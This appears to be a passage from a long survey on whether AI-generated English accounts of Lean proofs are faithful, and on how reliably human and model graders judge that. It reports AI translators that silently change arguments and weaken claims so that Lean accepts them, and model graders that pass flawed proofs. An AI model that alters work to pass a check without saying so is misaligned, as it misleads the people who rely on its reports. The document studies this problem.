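Translators also replace correct arguments. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-6 a correct proof that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The proof uses a basis in which A is diagonal to write the trace as a sum of squared eigenvalues. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot kept the original matrix and used its symmetry to write the trace as a sum of squared entries. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the chatbot's.

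They argue that the same thing happened in a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. The company released a written proof and a Lean proof. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The written argument came first. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that its agents reached their result on September 5 and that formalizing and verifying it with GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours.

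Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two proofs and described two mismatches. The first is in an estimate for a smooth function F on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite sides are joined). The proof solves an equation for an unknown function φ, given F, and has to control the derivatives of φ in terms of those of F. To control m derivatives of φ, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof uses m + 5.

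The reason is visible if F is written as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives make the waves shrink like |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies them by up to |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation costs one more factor of |k|. Here are the resulting powers:

> written proof: m + 1 − (m + 4) = −3
>
> Lean proof: m + 1 − (m + 5) = −4

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power below −2, so both arguments work. The written estimate is stronger because it needs less information about F, and the Lean estimate doesn't imply it.

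This is an altered claim, though probably harmless. The calculation supports the written estimate, and since F is smooth, all its derivatives exist. The Lean proof also reaches the final theorem with the weaker estimate. But another paper that used the stronger estimate couldn't cite the Lean proof for it.

The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions are the same. Both versions bound a term that involves the pressure, using a region whose size depends on R. Let B measure the difference between the two velocity fields in that region and A measure how rapidly the difference changes from point to point. With C as a constant, the bounds are:

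> written proof: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
>
> Lean proof: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The Lean bound depends on both A and B. The written proof's inequality bounds B in terms of A, so it can't remove A from the Lean bound.

The two proofs also differ in their arguments and dependencies, not only in their claims. The written proof cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof uses only a simpler fact about these operators and combines it with an inequality about derivatives, a step that introduces A. Lean's acceptance therefore gives no evidence of whether the written proof applies its cited theorem correctly.

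### What the mismatch does and doesn't imply

Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Some press coverage went further, such as *OpenAI* (Amprazis, 2026), an article on the Greek technology site Techmaniacs that presented the differences as calling the proof's validity into question. If the Lean proof is sound and states the theorem correctly, the theorem holds even if the written proof has errors. The mismatches remove one reason to trust the text, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong.

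OpenAI describes its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as offering formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers. It then states the two main Navier–Stokes theorems, but doesn't promise that every lemma has a counterpart. On a narrow reading, a different proof of the same theorems would be enough to meet this description. The criticism still applies to anyone who takes the Lean code as a check of the paper's argument.

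The evidence consists of only two examples. Bastounis and colleagues used ChatGPT-6 to look for discrepancies, and their prompts began by stating their concern that the translation was unfaithful. Such prompts can bias a model toward finding problems, but the researchers traced both examples through the paper and the code themselves. They expect to find more discrepancies, but they haven't estimated what share of the lemmas differ.

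They attribute the mismatches to how such translations are produced. A model writes Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. Nothing in this loop compares the proof's reasoning with the text. If the text contains an error that its proof depends on, the model can finish only by departing from the text.

They add that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to check that the new text is accurate and compare it with the old one. Back-translation provides no guarantee, but it can still reveal a repair, as it did for van Doorn and colleagues, as long as the comparison starts from the finished Lean proof.

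### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. Their example is an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials. For each polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), the textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

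The identity is school algebra, but it assumes that N exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, N does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 give a solution for every n. In that case, the textbook's sentence refers to an undefined number.

Lean can still accept a translation. Its function `sInf` returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses `sInf` gets N = 0 and r = 1, and the identity compiles. This silently repairs the definition, and the translator needs no clever mathematics because the library supplies the missing value.

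According to the theorem, no program can decide whether N exists for every polynomial with at least nine variables besides n. This holds even if the program can use an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. Showing that one value of n has no solution can already require ruling out infinitely many possibilities, and the program may have to do this for infinitely many values of n.

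The researchers make the problem harder without limit by adding more layers of "there is" and "for every" to the definition. This is what they mean by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. More exactly, no program can always either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists, even with the help of any fixed oracle of this kind.

### One given pair of texts

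The theorem concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every item on an infinite list. It doesn't make any particular item hard. One line of algebra settles x₁ + x₂ − n, for example. The theorem also doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues think a trustworthy translator would have to do this.

Even in this example, the difficulty depends on what counts as a faithful translation. The textbook's sentence has one meaning, but it assumes that N exists. A translator could write in Lean that N exists and that the identity holds. This statement is well-formed for every polynomial and false when N doesn't exist, so the translator can write it without knowing whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues instead require the translator to refuse when N doesn't exist, which means it has to settle that mathematical question before it can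 translate.

A grader who compares a written proof with its Lean source has a much smaller task. Both texts are finished, and the grader only has to check how each one treats the existence of N, not determine whether N exists. If the Lean proof shows that N exists and the written proof assumes it, the written proof has left out a step. If neither gives a reason, both have the gap.

The example does show a mistake that models could make when translating Lean into English. In Lean, an expression that uses `sInf` means "the smallest such number, or 0 if there is none". A model would naturally write "the smallest such number", which is fine if the set can't be empty. If the set can be empty, the English may describe a number that doesn't exist, where the Lean proof uses 0. To catch this, graders can check whether the Lean proof shows that the set has an element.

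## How reliable human and model graders are

Every measure of fidelity at some point requires a grader to judge whether a sentence matches a Lean step, whether an omission matters, or whether two reasons are equivalent. If competent graders often disagree, a text's score depends on who graded it.

### How far mathematicians agree on validity

Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether a proof is valid, which a grader can answer without a source. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident, but most of those who had accepted it stood by their verdict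 after reading an objection from other mathematicians. Many of them therefore disagreed about whether the flaw mattered, rather than having simply overlooked it.

Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 of them to evaluate five arguments. *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021) reports that more than 98% agreed on three of the five, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on examples. They were divided on the other two, with 62% accepting a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepting a purely visual one.

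Most proofs written from Lean use standard inferences, so people should usually agree on whether the proofs are valid. They may agree less on how much detail a proof needs. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) had 112 mathematicians rate a short proof that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The ratings for precision, which combined words such as "careful" and "rigorous", varied widely. One group of 51 gave the proof high ratings on average, while the other 61 formed two groups that gave it low ones. Graders make a similar judgment when they decide whether a written proof may leave out a step.

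Graders can settle some of these disagreements by looking up the argument in the source proof. But they have to be able to read Lean and work out what the code doesn't display. In the primes proof, for example, the assumption p ≤ n appears only in the proof state.

A grader who knows that Lean accepted the source may also trust the text too much and read a doubtful sentence charitably. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that some mathematicians are sometimes convinced by authority, not only by deduction.

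### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree on most claims simply because most claims are fine. Suppose that they each check the same 100 claims:

| | Grader B: supported | Grader B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: supported | 84 | 6 |
| Grader A: unsupported | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 claims. But each grader calls 90% of the claims supported, so if both had assigned labels at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 82%:

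> chance agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It is 0 when graders agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

> κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The low κ reflects disagreement about the claims that matter most. Of the 16 claims that at least one grader flagged, the graders agreed on only 4. If each grader had called half the claims supported, the same 88% agreement would have given κ = 0.76.

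Kappa can also mislead, because it tends to fall when one label is rare, even if the graders are equally careful. A study should therefore publish the full table of its graders' labels. Hattori and colleagues' test of step explanations used a single grader, so agreement between graders can't be calculated.

### Reviewers who compare English with Lean

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how reliably people compare English with Lean, though only for theorem statements that models translated into Lean. Three reviewers with graduate training scored the translations from 0 to 10, and translations that scored at least 9 counted as faithful.

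On 59 translations by Harmonic's system Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed 76–91% of the time. On a harder set of 69 translations, all of which a model grader had rejected, they agreed only 70–75% of the time, with kappas from 0.12 to 0.27.

Some disagreements came from a detail of Mathlib. In one theorem, a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix, which has no true inverse, as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the Lean hypotheses but not the conclusion. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2.

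In another case, the reviewers appear to have understood the Lean but applied different standards. The English statement is that the map from x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism between groups. The Lean statement is only that the map is injective, because Mathlib's definition of the map already makes it a homomorphism. The reviewers gave scores of 7, 10 and 6. Similarly, if the Lean source of a written proof uses Mathlib's map and the text states only that the map is injective, graders may disagree about whether the text should also state that it is a homomorphism.

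A majority can also be wrong. Two of the three reviewers accepted a translation that used Mathlib's `HasSum` for a convergent series of real numbers. `HasSum` implies that the series converges absolutely, which the English statement doesn't assume. A model translating from Lean could make the opposite mistake and write only that the series converges. A grader would have to know Mathlib's definition to notice the weakened assumption.

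### Fourteen reviewers of Euclid

Mao and colleagues studied human judgments of whole proofs by asking reviewers to compare the team's Lean versions of Euclid's proofs with those in LeanEuclid, an earlier project. The reviewers were researchers and students who knew Lean and geometry. They saw Euclid's text beside each version and could inspect the proof state at every line.

The study used 30 of the 48 propositions in Book I. Reviewers rated each version from 0 to 5 on how well it preserved Euclid's route to the conclusion. A 3 means the main route is recognizable but has notable omissions, unclear automation or similar problems, and a 4 means only minor formal differences remain. The 14 reviewers completed 127 comparisons, each with two fidelity ratings and three preference judgments, totaling 254 ratings and 381 preferences.

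The new versions averaged 4.52 and LeanEuclid's averaged 3.68. The preferences pointed the same way:

| Question | Preferred the new version |
|---|---|
| Which makes the argument easier to follow? | 63.0% |
| Which better represents Euclid's proof? | 73.2% |
| Which is better overall? | 62.2% |

The remaining answers include both preferences for LeanEuclid and ties. The advantage was largest on the second question, which comes closest to measuring fidelity. Some reviewers evidently thought a version represented Euclid better without being easier to follow.

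Mao and colleagues don't report how closely the reviewers agreed, although each proposition received about four reviews. This is a minor weakness when comparing two systems, because much of the disagreement averages out over 127 reviews, but it matters more when judging a single proof. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 3 have the same average as 4, 5, 4 and 5, but in the first case one reviewer may have found a serious omission that the others missed.

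The researchers hid which project each version came from and removed comments that would have revealed it. Reviewers may still have learned to recognize each project's style, because the new versions have a named step for each of Euclid's assertions, whereas LeanEuclid often uses one automated tactic for several sentences.

### A five-part rubric for model graders

Mao and colleagues also had language models grade the proofs, with a rubric of five scores from 0 to 5:

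| Score | What the grader compares |
|---|---|
| Object correspondence | whether points, lines and angles play the same roles as in Euclid |
| Proof-step coverage | whether each of Euclid's essential steps appears |
| Proof-structure fidelity | whether the steps depend on one another in the same way, including cases and contradictions |
| Cited-dependency fidelity | whether the proof uses the results that Euclid cites, at the same points |
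| Assumptions and side conditions | whether Euclid's text or setting justifies every extra condition |

The model is prompted not to penalize details that Lean requires, so most additions don't lower the score unless they introduce an unjustified assumption. To grade written proofs, the rubric would need another score for unsupported steps.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, the new version did better on 26 of the 48 propositions in Book I, LeanEuclid did better on 5, and they tied on 17. That is a ratio of 5.2 to 1 in favor of the new version, compared with 2.89 to 1 when people judged. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because people answered preference questions about 30 propositions and the model applied the rubric to all 48. The new version came out ahead both times, but these totals can't show whether it did so on the same propositions.

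The model may also have had help that the human graders didn't. Its prompt mentions "sentence-level annotations", so the files it graded may have contained Euclid's sentences next to the matching Lean steps. The researchers removed these annotations from the human study. The model grader, Opus 4.6, also belongs to the same family as Opus 4.8, which wrote the new proofs. To check that the result didn't depend on one grader, Mao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GLM-5, a model from another developer.

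### Models that pass flawed proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on a much larger set of proofs. Its 272 problems cover ten subjects at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models attempted each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The proofs have no formal source, so the graders judged their validity rather than their fidelity.

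The researchers recruited 48 experts, who spent over 1,000 hours grading. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows small gaps in the explanation. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Here are three of the model graders, with "flawed" meaning that the experts failed the proof and "sound" that they passed it:

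| Grader | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | κ with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 0.28 |

The kappas and the rounded percentages follow from the published rates.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is closest to the experts', but only because its two kinds of error partly cancel. Out of 100 proofs, it would pass about 13 flawed ones and fail about 8 sound ones. A pass rate close to the experts' is therefore poor evidence that a model can identify the flawed proofs.

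The errors also depend on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think that people accepted steps left implicit in standard calculations, while the models penalized them. A model that grades fidelity might likewise penalize a readable proof for omissions that a mathematician would consider routine.

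Better instructions may not solve this. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them, but its agreement with the experts barely changed. The correlation went from 0.69 to 0.67, and the average difference from 0.13 to 0.14. The experts had graded only by the first rubric, so if the model had followed the second closely, its scores should have moved further from theirs. GPT-5.2 Pro apparently graded mostly by its own standard. A fidelity grader has to count a true but unsupported remark as an error, and a model that tends to reward correct mathematics may not follow that instruction consistently.

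These graders are old as of late 2026, and current models may do better. The graders also had no Lean source. A source would help them catch some errors, because they could look for each claim in it, but they would also have to compare the proof with a long, technical text.

### Two models and a human majority

Zhang and colleagues reached a more encouraging result with theorem statements. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. To test this rule, they took a random sample of 60 university-level statements, which Aristotle translated into Lean. One output was missing, and the rule agreed with the majority of the three reviewers on 54 of the other 59 (91.5%):

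| | Reviewers: faithful | Reviewers: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 44 | 2 |
| Rule rejects | 3 | 10 |

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 96%. The kappa is 0.75, but six of the translations didn't compile, and both the rule and the reviewers' guidelines automatically counted them as unfaithful. On the 53 that compiled, agreement is still 91% (48 of 53), but the kappa falls to 0.56.

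The rule was more reliable when it accepted a translation than when it rejected one. The reviewers disagreed with 2 of its 46 acceptances and with 3 of its 7 rejections of translations that compiled. In a separate check of 67 such rejections from another system, they judged 13 of the translations faithful.

Adding Gemini as a second grader helped little, because it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems in the study. Two graders that make the same mistakes provide much less assurance than two independent ones, and both models wrongly accepted the translation that used `HasSum` for an ordinary convergent series.

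The human standard isn't fully independent of the models either. Two reviewers, both co-authors of the paper, reported some use of language models while grading, and the third reported none. The rule agreed with the first two on 88% and 95% of the Aristotle translations and with the third on 74%. Model assistance may have brought the first two closer to the rule, but three reviewers are too few to tell. The standard also depends on requiring a majority rather than unanimity. Of the 44 translations that the rule accepted and all three reviewers scored, the reviewers unanimously approved only 32.

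### Why whole proofs are harder

A theorem statement is short, and a grader only has to give one verdict on it. A written proof contains many claims, each of which needs its own verdict. The text on the infinitude of primes makes about 12. If a grader were right about each one 91.5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 12 right only about a third of the time:

> 0.915¹² ≈ 0.34

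Mistakes in the same proof are rarely independent, and a single claim may be easier to judge than a whole theorem statement. The calculation still shows why a good result for statements doesn't carry over directly to proofs.

Grading proofs also requires judgments that grading statements doesn't. A faithful statement has to keep every assumption, while a faithful proof may leave out routine steps. A grader has to decide which steps are routine and whether each reason the proof gives is the right one.

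### Mostly false alarms in a good text

As texts improve, a grader's warnings become less informative even if the grader stays the same. Suppose that it catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. These are the results for two texts with 100 claims each:

| Unsupported claims | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 7 | 79% |
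| 1 | 0.9 on average | 9.9 on average | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar result when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a later review found real errors in only 4. The review attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the grader, and the rest to defective benchmark statements or a mixture of the two.

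Claude Opus 5.5, which had access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the review. Because the models could also be wrong, Zhang and colleagues tested them on the 69 rejected translations that people had already labeled. The models found 47 of the 57 errors that the human majority had found, and flagged 4 of the 12 translations that the majority considered faithful. Lean confirmed that two of those four flags were correct. In one case, the translation had dropped the assumption a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

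Some evidence that GPT-5.2 is an unreliable grader doesn't depend on comparing it with another grader. It sometimes gave nearly identical translations very different scores, in one case 10 and 2. In nine pairs that it graded differently, the two statements were proved equivalent in Lean. These proofs show that the grader was inconsistent if they derive the statements from each other rather than proving each one separately.

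For written proofs, a grader's flag should be a reason to recheck the passage. A study that counts every flag as an error may report ten errors in a nearly faultless text.

### Models grading their own writing

A model might prefer text that resembles its own. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores that graders gave to models of their own family and to others, after accounting for the experts' scores and each grader's overall strictness. The differences ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale, negligible next to the errors in combinatorics.

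Presentation mattered somewhat more. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX. The correlations were 0.169 and 0.157, so the amount of LaTeX accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such pattern.

Shared misunderstandings are probably a greater danger in fidelity tests than favoritism. If a model describes `HasSum` as ordinary convergence, a grader from the same family may make the same mistake when it reads the Lean source. A grader from another family helps only if it makes different errors, and the overlap between GPT-5.2's and Gemini's errors shows that it may not.

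### Planted errors as a test with known answers

Researchers can test graders with planted errors instead of treating other graders as the standard. Weber (2008) describes such a study, in which 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two for legitimate mathematical reasons. A test should therefore ask graders to identify the error, since they can reach the right verdict by luck.

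For written proofs, the Lean source provides the answer key. A researcher could start with a faithful text on the primes theorem and make several versions, each with at most one change:

| Change to the text | What the grader should report |
|---|---|
| Add a remark based on Bertrand's postulate | an unsupported step, although the remark is true |
| Leave out the claim that p divides n! | an omission |
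| Take p to be the largest prime factor of n! + 1 | an altered claim, although the argument still works |
| Say that n! + 1 is not 1 because it has the prime factor p | a changed dependency and a circular argument |
| Reword the text without changing the mathematics | no error |

This suggested design combines ideas from the studies of translation into Lean and is not an established test. It includes errors that a grader checking only validity would miss, because the first and third versions are still valid proofs. The reworded version shows how often the grader raises false alarms and prevents a grader from doing well just by detecting edits.

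Measuring a grader's success rate precisely requires many planted errors. If a grader finds 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 70–97%. Researchers should also report the success rate for each kind of error separately, because a grader that catches every omission may still miss every step whose stated reason was changed.

Once they know how often a grader catches errors and raises false alarms, they can correct its totals. Suppose that it catches 90% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and flags 12% of the claims in a new set of texts. If e is the true share of unsupported claims, then:

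> 0.12 = 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e), so e = 0.025

The texts would therefore have about 2.5 unsupported claims per 100, not 12. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, and would be almost 5 per 100 if that rate were 8% instead of 10%.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones models make, so a test could include real errors people have found in earlier texts. The starting text also has to be faithful, or a grader that finds an unnoticed error in it will appear to have raised a false alarm.

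### Is there a reliable check?

In October 2026, Jana and colleagues wrote that there was no reliable way to check whether a Lean proof and an English proof follow each other. They said existing methods rely on model graders, which give varying answers and are slow at scoring many attempts at once. They gave this as their reason for leaving proof faithfulness out of their system's training reward and relying on formal checks instead.

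A slow grader is less of a problem outside training. A researcher checking one important written proof can wait, and can run the grader several times to see how much its answers vary. But running it again won't correct a mistake it makes every time.

The remark is also slightly too broad about existing methods. Its examples are ProofScore and FaithformBench, but FaithformBench gets its verdicts from Lean, not from a model grader.

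The review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also from October 2026, suggests that model graders can now make some fidelity judgments about as well as individual people. When two of the human reviewers agreed about a rejected translation, the models matched them 84–91% of the time, compared with 77–84% for the third reviewer. But the human reviewers often disagreed, so matching them doesn't make a grader reliable. The review also covered only theorem statements that another grader had already rejected, so it doesn't show how well the models would compare a whole written proof with its Lean source.

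## Written accounts of research proofs in Lean

There is no reliable grader yet for written accounts of Lean proofs. Mathematicians who want to explain a research proof from its Lean code have so far relied mainly on their own reading, on tables that show where each lemma appears in the code, and on plain statements of what they left out. Erdős Problem 728 has a short Lean proof and a complete written account, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no written account when it appeared.

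### Erdős Problem 728

A website collects the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Number 728 concerns how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × k!. In January 2026, AI systems proved that the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many a, b and n, even if a and b have to stay well away from 0 and n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI on its own.

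The argument went through four versions:

1. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument.
2. Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof.
3. The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof.
4. Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to extract an ordinary proof from the simplified version.

The source proof is therefore the third version. The written account may not show GPT-5.2 Pro's argument, because Aristotle could have changed that argument in either run. In another proof, Aristotle changed the argument by replacing a map that wasn't injective.

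The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The problem is then to show that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). This holds if no prime p divides C(m + k, k) more times than it divides C(2m, m). By Kummer's theorem, the number of times that p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides C(10, 5) = 252 = 2² × 63 exactly twice.

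Primes above 2k cause no trouble. For the smaller primes p, the proof needs an m that produces many carries in every base p, while none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. It counts the values of m from M to 2M that fail at least one of these conditions. When M is large, there are fewer of these than the M + 1 integers in the range, so at least one m works.

### A table of 14 lemmas

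Sothanaphan's account divides this argument into 14 lemmas and ends with a table that matches each one to parts of the Lean file. Here are five of its rows, with short descriptions added:

| In the text | In the Lean file |
|---|---|
| Lemma 1, the restatement with binomial coefficients | no separate lemma, only rewriting inside two other proofs |
| Lemma 2, what each prime has to satisfy | `lemma_val_reduction` |
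| Lemma 3, Kummer's theorem | Mathlib's `padicValNat_choose` |
| Lemma 4, a bound on how often p divides (m + 1)⋯(m + k) | an argument inside `lemma_small_primes_good`, with two helper lemmas |
| Lemma 13, that fewer than M + 1 values of m fail | an argument inside `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c`, with "various auxiliary lemmas" |

A reader who doubts Lemma 4, for example, can use the table to go straight to the relevant code, which would otherwise be hard to find because no separate Lean lemma states Lemma 4. If the entries are right, the table also shows that each of the 14 lemmas has some basis in the Lean code.

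It doesn't show that the text and the code state or prove each lemma the same way. For instance, Lemma 7 is an inequality that ends in "+ 3", and its Lean counterpart is `lemma_threshold_weak_uniform`. One can't tell from the name whether the Lean inequality also has the "+ 3", or what is weak about it.

Another limitation is that the table starts from the text, so a step of the Lean proof that the text leaves out might not have a row. Of the two fractions, the table helps a grader check support but not coverage. To find omissions, a grader would need a second table that starts from the Lean file.

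The account has a small mismatch that a table of lemmas can't show. For each prime p, the proof counts the large digits among the last L base-p digits of m, where a large digit is one that always produces a carry. If μ is the average number of large digits, then m is bad when it has fewer than μ/2 of them. To count the bad values, the text uses the set of digit patterns with *at most* μ/2 large digits, and states that the bad values are "exactly" those whose patterns belong to this set. That isn't quite true, because a pattern with exactly μ/2 large digits belongs to the set but isn't bad. In binary with L = 4, for example, μ is 2, so 0001 is such a pattern.

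The mistake is harmless because an upper limit on the larger set is also an upper limit on the bad values. But it confuses < and ≤, as the primes proof did. To tell whether the mistake came from the Lean file or the translation, a grader would have to read the code that the table points to.

### The lemma that only Lean uses

The text includes Lemma 9 because the Lean file uses it, although the written proof never does, as Sothanaphan explains in a remark below the lemma.

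The lemma before it, Lemma 8, limits how many values of m from M to 2M can leave a remainder in a given set S when divided by Q:

> number of values ≤ |S| × ((M + 1)/Q + 2)

Lemma 9 divides this by M + 1, the number of values in the range. If Q is at most M^0.9, the result is a limit on the proportion:

> proportion ≤ |S|/Q + 2/M^0.1

The written proof gets its count of bad values directly from Lemma 8, while the Lean proof apparently goes through Lemma 9. The resulting error terms differ slightly, but both are negligible when M is large.

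A comparison of dependency arrows would flag this as a difference, since the text includes Lemma 9 but doesn't use it. Without the remark, readers couldn't know that the Lean proof is different, and might wonder what the lemma is for. Because the writer declared the change, a grader should record it separately from one the writer didn't notice.

### What the author checked

ChatGPT wrote a large part of the text. Sothanaphan reports that he rewrote significant portions and checked everything by hand, to roughly the standard he would apply to his own work before submitting it to a journal. He links to the conversation with ChatGPT and warns that the text may still contain mistakes.

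The manual check is serious, but it mainly tests validity. An author preparing a journal submission asks whether each step follows, so a sound argument that isn't in the Lean file would pass. Sothanaphan doesn't describe comparing each proof with the code line by line or mention a second checker. Together, the table and the manual check make it likely that the account is correct and follows the Lean proof in outline, but they are weaker evidence that each lemma's written proof is the one in the file.

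The account also goes beyond its source by proving stronger theorems in its appendices. One proof adjusts the original argument. ChatGPT drafted another, which Sothanaphan edited and checked, and which uses a new lemma, Lemma 15, that has no row in the table. Because these results are in separate appendices, readers are unlikely to assume that Lean has checked them. Mixing them in with the first 14 lemmas would have left the account just as correct but made it less clear what the Lean file covers.

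### Four questions about Lean code

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was released without a paper. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the trivial ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with Claude, on November 20, 2026, in 175,187 Lean files. Jay (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, that only one of the files had any comments. According to Torres, Terence Tao ranked the proof as the least "digested" of three results announced that day.

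Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on the Xena blog that people should ask about AI-generated Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as criteria when they certified the proof:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it. |
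| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the statements. |
| Could the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independent checkers accepted it, and two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false one. |

The first question can be much harder than it was here. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. A written account would probably just use the groups' usual names, and readers would assume that the Lean definitions describe the same groups.

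None of the four questions is about a written proof. The checks that individual mathematicians published, such as those in Sutherland's (2026) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, don't address written proofs either. They cover compilation, axioms, kernels and the match between statements. This was not a shortcoming for the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no written proof to check.

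By contrast, all 722 of OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 have a text. About 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. Buzzard pointed out in his Xena post that for many of the papers, nobody had yet gone through all four questions. He had no reason to expect the code to fail, but even good answers to all four questions would leave the text unchecked. Such answers would not reveal mismatches like those that Bastounis and colleagues found between OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs.

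OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Translating them into Lean might have exposed the error, but if the translator had fixed it in the Lean code without reporting it, the papers would still have contained the error while being labelled "checked in Lean".

### A guide with thirteen unproved hypotheses

The first long account of the Riemann proof appeared within a day. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page version on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote both using Claude, Codex and Gemini, as an aid to studying the proof.

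The guide does not follow the Lean code closely, and isn't meant to. It covers only the Riemann zeta function, while the Lean proof also covers the more general Dirichlet L-functions, and it aims at the style of classical analytic number theory. The argument has three levels:

- The Riemann hypothesis follows from an inequality called (M), which is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates for Dirichlet characters.
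- The guide proves the two estimates, for suitably chosen auxiliary primes, from theorems in the literature.
- It doesn't prove (M), but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms. It proves none of the thirteen outright.

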